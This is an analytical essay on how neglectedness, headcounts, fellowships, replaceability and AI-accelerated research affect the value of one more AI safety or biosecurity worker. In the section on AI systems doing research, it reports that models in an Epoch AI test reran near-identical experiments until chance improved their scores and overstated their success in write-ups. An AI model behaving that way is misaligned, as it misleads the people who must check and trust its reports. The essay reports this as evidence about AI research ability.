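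Work on some problems has no value until it is finished. *Against neglectedness* gives AI alignment as a possible example, if any remaining flaw in the design could be fatal. Every hour of the work is then needed, so each is equally valuable and returns don't diminish. Cotton-Barratt's first model answers this objection fairly well, because it also assumes that partial progress is worthless. Returns still diminish in expectation, because nobody knows how much work is enough and an early doubling requires far fewer people than a late one.

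That reply works only if the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. People campaigning for a law know roughly how many votes they need. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* notes that, if everyone knew how the votes stood, winning over another legislator would be worth nothing unless theirs was the deciding vote. This is a reason to be more careful with the 1/N rule in AI governance than in technical research.

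The same essay questions whether diminishing returns should be the default. A firm with increasing returns can expand, cut prices and take over the market, so economists expect surviving firms to have grown until returns stop increasing. A research field with increasing returns can't attract donors this way, and they may never find out that their money would do more good there.

### Why a field is small

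*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* gives a formal version of Karnofsky's worry that a field may be small because informed people think the work is hopeless. The value of one more person is

(p + u) ÷ N

where p is the importance and tractability you can see and u is whatever you have missed. If other people decide at random where to work, u has nothing to do with N, and small fields are better by the full factor. If other people know things you don't, fields with low N will tend to have low u, and the advantage shrinks. In the extreme case, everyone shares your values and is fully informed, so they move between causes until one more person is worth the same everywhere. A headcount then gives no guidance, and the causes with nobody in them are the worst.

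The extreme case describes society as a whole poorly. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) argues that if you value something K times as much as society does, working on it should do K times as much good by your standards. This is because society stops funding each cause when further work no longer seems worth the money, while you would have kept funding it for longer. Many people who work on existential risk care much more about future generations than most governments and voters do, which explains the field's size without assuming that the work is hopeless.

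But K should be measured relative to the least committed funder who still finds the cause worthwhile, not the average person. In AI safety and catastrophic biological risk, that funder may have nearly the same values as the person using the formula. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of both, can move money between them. If it has already divided its funding so that one more person would be equally valuable in either field, Snyder-Beattie's risk estimates and the headcounts of 1,100 for AI and 160 for biology would imply that AI is only 23 to 69 per cent as tractable as biology. AI would have more staff because it is the bigger risk, and biology's low headcount would be no reason to prefer biology.

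Coefficient Giving surely hasn't balanced the fields that precisely, because some grants take years to arrange and suitable people may be hard to find. Still, this is a strong objection to ranking AI against biosecurity by headcount, though a much weaker one to the claim that both are neglected compared with problems most people already care about.

Founders Pledge answers the objection by asking why a problem is neglected. It calls a problem unduly neglected if people avoid it for reasons unrelated to how much good a donation would do. It found several such reasons for the neglect of work on limiting a nuclear war after the first weapon explodes. According to Acton, people on the left don't want to admit that anyone could control a nuclear war, because that might justify new weapons, while people on the right fear looking like Dr Strangelove. Foundation boards may also dislike the subject's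 association with Cold War hawks.

Some funders think the work is futile because they expect any nuclear war to escalate. Founders Pledge replies that nobody knows this, since no war between nuclear powers has tested the theory. That makes the low headcount weak evidence of intractability, though it doesn't show that the work is tractable. Neglect is harder to dismiss as evidence of intractability in research on ageing. 80,000 Hours says the field is neglected partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard, and they are presumably best placed to know.

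### Work still to come

A headcount measures present effort, but how much one more person adds also depends on the work others will do before the problem is settled. *About the neglectedness of longtermism and future work* argues that problems on longer timescales will receive more future work, and that people should count this work when comparing how neglected problems are.

If AI safety grows from 1,100 people at 30 per cent a year, it will have accumulated about 16,000 person-years of work after five years and 215,000 after fifteen. Under logarithmic returns, an extra year of work now is worth about 14 times as much if the decisive moment comes in five years as it is if that moment comes in fifteen. This is an argument for preparing for the early case even if it is less likely. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that this reasoning omits major considerations in favour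 of longer timelines, and that the expected value of the future also matters.

Future work changes the comparison between AI and biology only if the fields grow at different rates. If biology stayed at 160 people for ten years while AI grew at 30 per cent a year, AI would receive 33 times as much work as biology over the decade. Using Snyder-Beattie's figure of 30 per cent, one more person in AI would then be worth only 0.3 to 0.9 times as much as one more in biology. But biology is growing too. Coefficient Giving's commitments to each field have risen at least fivefold since 2024, so there is no strong reason to expect the gap in staff to widen that much.

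People who start early can also attract and train those who come later, so the amount of future work isn't fixed. *About the neglectedness of longtermism and future work* acknowledges this but has no method for including it. No headcount includes research that AI systems may do themselves.

### Work outside the count

People who don't belong to the specialised field also contribute, as *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argued in 2020. If N people work on a problem directly and outsiders do the equivalent of M more, one additional person adds

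k/(N + M)

80,000 Hours usually counts only direct workers (N) when scoring neglectedness, and accounts for outsiders' work (M) by lowering solvability. Doubling a field of 100 people solves much less of the problem if outsiders already do the work of 900. This method is sound, but anyone who compares problems by direct workers alone and assumes they are equally solvable ignores the outsiders' work.

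The comparison with biology favours AI more when the counts include university and company researchers in AI safety and, at partial weight, people in ordinary biosecurity. The earlier rough estimates on that basis were about 1,600 full-time equivalents for AI safety and 2,000 for biological risk. One more person in AI would then be worth 13 to 38 times as much as one in biology if the AI risk is 30 per cent, and 1.3 to 3.8 times as much if it is 3 per cent.

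The weight given to academics may be too high. One commenter on the 2020 post said most university safety researchers had supervisors without good ideas about long-term alignment. The commenter also noticed that the post listed nine relevant academic contributions over two decades, then mentioned two from the specialised community in a single year that seemed more important.

Adding M to N also assumes that outsiders can replace specialists, which is more reasonable for an engineered flu virus than for mirror bacteria, where M is probably close to zero.

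## What one more researcher adds

Someone who decides to work on AI safety rarely raises the headcount by exactly one, although the 1/N rule assumes they do. An applicant may fail to get a job, or may get one that another good candidate would otherwise have taken. But an experienced manager can make it possible to hire several more people.

### Many juniors, few people to supervise them

Junior technical researchers are in good supply. They usually enter the field through a research fellowship, typically a few months' work on a project under an experienced mentor. These fellowships will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people McAleese found in the whole field a year earlier. If 80 per cent wanted to stay, 1,600 to 2,000 people would be looking for work. But a field of 1,600 full-time equivalents that grows by 29 to 40 per cent a year adds only about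 460 to 640 posts. The real gap is smaller, because some people do several fellowships or already have a job to return to, and people who leave the field create vacancies. Even so, many graduates will probably not find a post in their first year.

MATS offered places in its summer 2026 fellowship to 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7 per cent, according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. A language model screened and scored applications in the early rounds, which 804 applicants passed. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and the 63 who were not offered places went on a waiting list. In summer 2022, MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants. Pivotal, a similar fellowship, accepts about 3 per cent and puts the usual range at 1 to 5 per cent.

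These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, since people apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 3 per cent chance at each of ten programmes would have a 26 per cent chance of getting into at least one. In practice the programmes select similar people, so weak applicants tend to fail everywhere and strong ones tend to get several offers.

The field is very small but slow to absorb newcomers, because employers are short of experienced researchers to supervise them. Employers therefore hire only the few newcomers who can already work without much help. Research managers are especially hard to find. If a manager can supervise four juniors (an invented ratio), hiring one more manager makes room for five people, including the manager, while one more junior applicant doesn't create any openings.

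But a lack of willing mentors can't be the whole explanation. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in 2022, and only 27 per cent of those who offered for its winter 2026 fellowship. The limit must be the number of mentors MATS rates highly, or the money and staff to run a larger programme. MATS has since moved to three fellowships a year to expand its capacity.

Shortages outside technical research take different forms.

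| Kind of work | Supply of newcomers | Whom employers struggle to find |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and governance | 15 to 20 fellowships, some of which left places empty | People with both technical and policy knowledge, and experienced political operators |
| Operations and building up the field | Often hundreds of applicants for a post | Senior managers who also know the field |
| Information security | Very few training programmes | Specialists, above all for AI companies |
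| Grant-making | 30 to 60 people in the world already do this | People who can judge projects across the field |

The shortage of people is most striking in grant-making. If philanthropists commit about $1.5 billion to AI safety in 2026, each grant-maker will have to place $25 million to $50 million. Grant-makers say they leave promising projects unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. Foundations are hiring, and Longview went from four grant-makers to ten within a year, but recruits need good judgement about a field that few people know well. Some projects also lack money because Coefficient Giving, which probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic funding, doesn't support certain kinds of group.

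The evidence on all these shortages is thin. Most of it comes from MATS and from Coefficient Giving's grant-makers, who want to draw people into the work they support. Governance organisations publish almost nothing about the posts they can't fill, and the evidence for a shortage of founders is anecdotal.

### Where the fellows go

MATS has trained 446 fellows over four years and reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni went on to work in AI safety. If that rate held for all 446, about 360 would have done so, equal to about a third of McAleese's 1,100. MATS had earlier followed up with fellows who stayed on for an extension in 2024. Within five months, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety and another 22 per cent were doing some related work. A third were doing independent research, and McAleese's list would have missed nearly all of them.

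An alumni survey that MATS ran in 2025 can't show how many alumni went to work for AI companies. In one recent cohort, 94 per cent of respondents appear under AI safety organisations and 100 per cent under leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap or one of them is mislabelled. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

The benefits respondents credited to MATS are more informative. Thirty-two mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills should mean more or better research, while a stronger CV mostly helps one person get a job ahead of another. In an earlier MATS survey, some alumni also thought the programme had sped up a particular outcome by more than six months. If a fellowship only brings someone into the field half a year early, it adds half a year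 of work rather than a whole career.

People also disagree about who the programme is adding. A critic who hires for Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, said that half of recent fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. MATS called this incorrect and said that mentors' ratings and fellows' technical scores had consistently risen. But it accepted that more of its mentors now choose people for their skill at machine-learning experiments than for their knowledge of safety strategy. If the critic is even partly right, the number of people in safety jobs is growing faster than the number working specifically on existential risk.

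### When someone else would have taken the job

Someone who takes a job that would have been filled anyway adds only the difference between their work and the next candidate's, adjusted for what each would otherwise have done. Career advisers call this replaceability.

Suppose Ana and Ben are the two best candidates for a research post. A year of Ana's work there would be worth 100 units, and a year of Ben's would be worth 85. If Ana turned the job down, her other work would still help with AI safety a little, and be worth 10 units. These values are invented.

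| If Ana turned the job down | Total if she takes it | Total if she doesn't | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would fill it | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Ben would fill it, and would otherwise leave the field | 100 | 85 + 10 = 95 | 5 |
| Ben would fill it, and would otherwise do safety work worth 60 | 100 + 60 = 160 | 85 + 10 = 95 | 65 |

In the last case Ana adds much more than the 15 units that separate her from Ben, because she frees him to do something else useful. If the three cases have chances of 20, 40 and 40 per cent, the expected gain is

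(0.2 × 90) + (0.4 × 5) + (0.4 × 65) = 46

So she adds a little under half of her own output to the field's total. If an average member of the field also produces 100 units, her decision raises the total in a field of 1,100 by 0.04 per cent, compared with the 0.09 per cent that the 1/N rule gives.

Which case applies depends on the job. When a MATS fellow drops out, the programme can turn to 63 people whom mentors have already ranked. Selection methods predict performance only moderately well. If the correlation were 0.4, a candidate who scored one standard deviation higher than another in the assessments would perform only 0.4 standard deviations better in the job, on average. The runner-up for a popular junior post is therefore probably almost as good as the winner, and how much the extra researcher adds depends mostly on whether the runner-up finds other useful work.

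A head of operations is much harder to replace. If an organisation has searched for a year without finding one, the right person adds the full value of the post, and possibly the work of several researchers whom the organisation couldn't otherwise have hired. Similarly, a qualified applicant adds the full value of a place on a policy fellowship that would otherwise have gone unfilled. A fellowship can reject nearly everyone and still have empty places if too few applicants meet its minimum standard.

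The 1/N rule describes a new post better than it describes a new applicant. A donor who funds an extra post adds one person to the field if someone from outside the field fills it. Philanthropic commitments to AI safety are growing about threefold in 2026, so employers are probably creating posts faster than before, and replaceability should matter less while that continues.

### How many people would be enough

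A reader commenting on Hilton's 2023 post suggested that the field needed at least a few thousand full-time equivalents, based on what similar problems had needed in the past. McAleese later used the same reasoning in comparing the field with the Human Genome Project, which involved 3,000 people, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which involved 2,000.

The two projects look alike only because the comparison leaves out how long they took. The genome project lasted 13 years, so 3,000 people would have done up to 39,000 person-years of work. The vaccine took less than a year, or under 2,000 person-years, though it built on decades of earlier research. Assuming the AI safety field always grew at 30 per cent a year, it had accumulated roughly 4,200 person-years by 2025. That is more than twice the work done on the vaccine and about a ninth of the work done on the genome, so we can't use these projects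 to estimate how much more AI safety needs.

Both examples are also successes. Thousands of researchers have worked for decades on fusion power and on Alzheimer's disease without solving either. Estimates of a problem's difficulty that are based only on successful projects will tend to be too low, because they leave out the hardest problems.

80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, in which 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and most thought alignment was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Some people think the only way to make powerful AI safe is to stop developing it altogether. If they are right, no number of technical researchers is enough, and the next person should work on policy.

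A few thousand people is perhaps a fair guess at the size a field needs to work on several approaches at once and train its own successors. AI safety has now reached that size, by 80,000 Hours' broad estimate, but that is no reason for it to stop growing. With logarithmic returns, the 3,001st person still adds about a third as much as the 1,001st. Whether that contribution is worthwhile depends on what else the person could do.

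### Work that might do harm

Some critics think some safety jobs make matters worse. One complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, although some were in IT support or product development. He also argued that the companies would use their real safety research to look responsible, fend off stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings he flagged but kept most of the others.

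A commenter replied that a safety researcher inside a company can do some good even without much power, by learning what the company is doing, talking to colleagues who build the systems, and exposing reckless behaviour that outsiders would never see. The researcher would also be in place if the company's priorities changed. The critic said this depended on whether staff would blow the whistle, and asked when they would if they weren't doing so now.

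If a company can easily fill a safety post, the arguments for taking it and for refusing it are both weaker, because accepting does little to improve the company's safety and refusing does little to damage its reputation. The choice matters more when the next candidate would be much less worried about the risk or much less willing to object.

The other complaint is that safety research speeds up AI development, as when a method for making models follow instructions also makes them easier to sell. We can estimate how large this effect would have to be. Suppose S people work on safety and C people on capabilities, and the C people together produce a year of AI progress each year. A safety researcher whose work helps capabilities by a fraction f of what an average capabilities researcher contributes brings AI forward by f/C years. Everyone in safety loses that much time to prepare, so the cost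 in person-years is

f × S ÷ C

This example sets S at 1,600 and C at 2,750, the hypothetical quarter of staff at four AI companies used above. If f is 10 per cent, the rest of the field loses 0.06 person-years of preparation for each year of safety work. Even if f is 100 per cent, the loss is 0.58 person-years, less than the one person-year the researcher adds. The true loss is probably smaller, because many capabilities researchers work elsewhere and computing power also drives progress.

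Ordinary spillovers are therefore a poor reason to keep people out of safety research, provided the research achieves something. The objection is much stronger in exceptional cases. Someone who matters as much as 20 capabilities researchers, perhaps by inventing a training method that every company adopts, would set the field back nearly 12 person-years for each year of work. People worried about AI risk also helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have sped up AI development more than many safety papers combined. The critic of MATS expects more start-ups from the safety community to sell training data to AI companies, though in late 2025 MATS knew of only two.

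### When AI systems do the research

A headcount measures the amount of research only if each person does a roughly constant amount, and that amount is changing. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included.

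Outsiders can't properly check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training without people, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half METR staff working for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. That is 0.05% of the field in McAleese's headcount. Few other AI safety projects of that size are likely to have informed the public as much.

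Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than twice the research labour, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, guesses that the figure is now about ten, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched this speed-up by hiring any number of people.

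Anthropic's staff informally report an even higher figure, about twelve. Other technical workers report much lower figures. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that they typically thought AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3, and METR saw reasons to think even these estimates were too high. The difference may come partly from Anthropic's stronger internal models, but self-reports are weak evidence in both cases.

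Tests on research tasks show which parts of the work AI systems can take over. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the design of experiments separately from the programming. On each of eight problems, a model or a human expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried them out. To reach the same score, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time of the best human attempt (a multiplier of 2.3, 95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much as a human expert.

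That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with fast feedback and clear scores, and gave them to the models ready-made.

Models did much worse when they had to make a discovery themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated their success. People had to check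 every result. The test covered only one discovery, and newer models that already knew the paper did better, though they still fell short.

Humans are also still better than AI at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with their preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher and 50 per cent for a coin toss. Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of good judgement, because the experts may share blind spots.

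Much of the work at a small non-profit isn't research in this sense. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular tasks of Epoch AI's staff, such as graphic design and project planning. The best two models scored 65 per cent by the standards Epoch applies to people. At that level, an organisation could hand over much of its work, but someone would still have to find and fix the other third.

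How this changes the value of one more person depends on whether AI systems do research on their own or make human researchers more productive. If they do the work of A people on their own, they count like the outsiders in the earlier formula, and adding one person to H humans adds k/(H + A). With 1,600 human full-time equivalents and AI systems doing the work of another 14,400, human labour is a tenth of the total, and one more person adds a tenth as much as before. But if AI makes each researcher u times as productive, the field produces k ln(uH), and one more person still adds k/H, because the newcomer's higher productivity is offset by everyone else's. The evidence from 2026 mostly fits the second formula, because people still choose the problems and check the results. As models come to need less supervision, the first formula will describe the field better, and a headcount will be a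 poor measure of how much research is being done.

Even then, some human work could matter more than it does today. Suppose AI systems eventually do the equivalent of 30,000 person-years of safety research. An ordinary project finished now would add almost nothing to that total, but finding a way to make the AI systems' research 1 per cent more useful, for instance by catching the kind of misleading result that Owen and Bye describe, would add the equivalent of 300 person-years. This favours early work on checking and directing the AI systems' research, before anyone has to rely on it. Such work would be worth much less if the AI systems soon found the same improvement themselves.

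Comparing the numbers of safety and capabilities staff also becomes unreliable. AI helps most where a computer can score the result, which is true of much capabilities research but only some safety research. TasteVal did, however, include training models to resist adversarial prompts. If AI made capabilities researchers ten times as productive and safety researchers three times (the second figure is invented), a ratio of seven to one in staff would become 23 to one in work done. How computing power is divided would be a better guide than staff numbers. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny, the company dropped that part of the assessment midway through.
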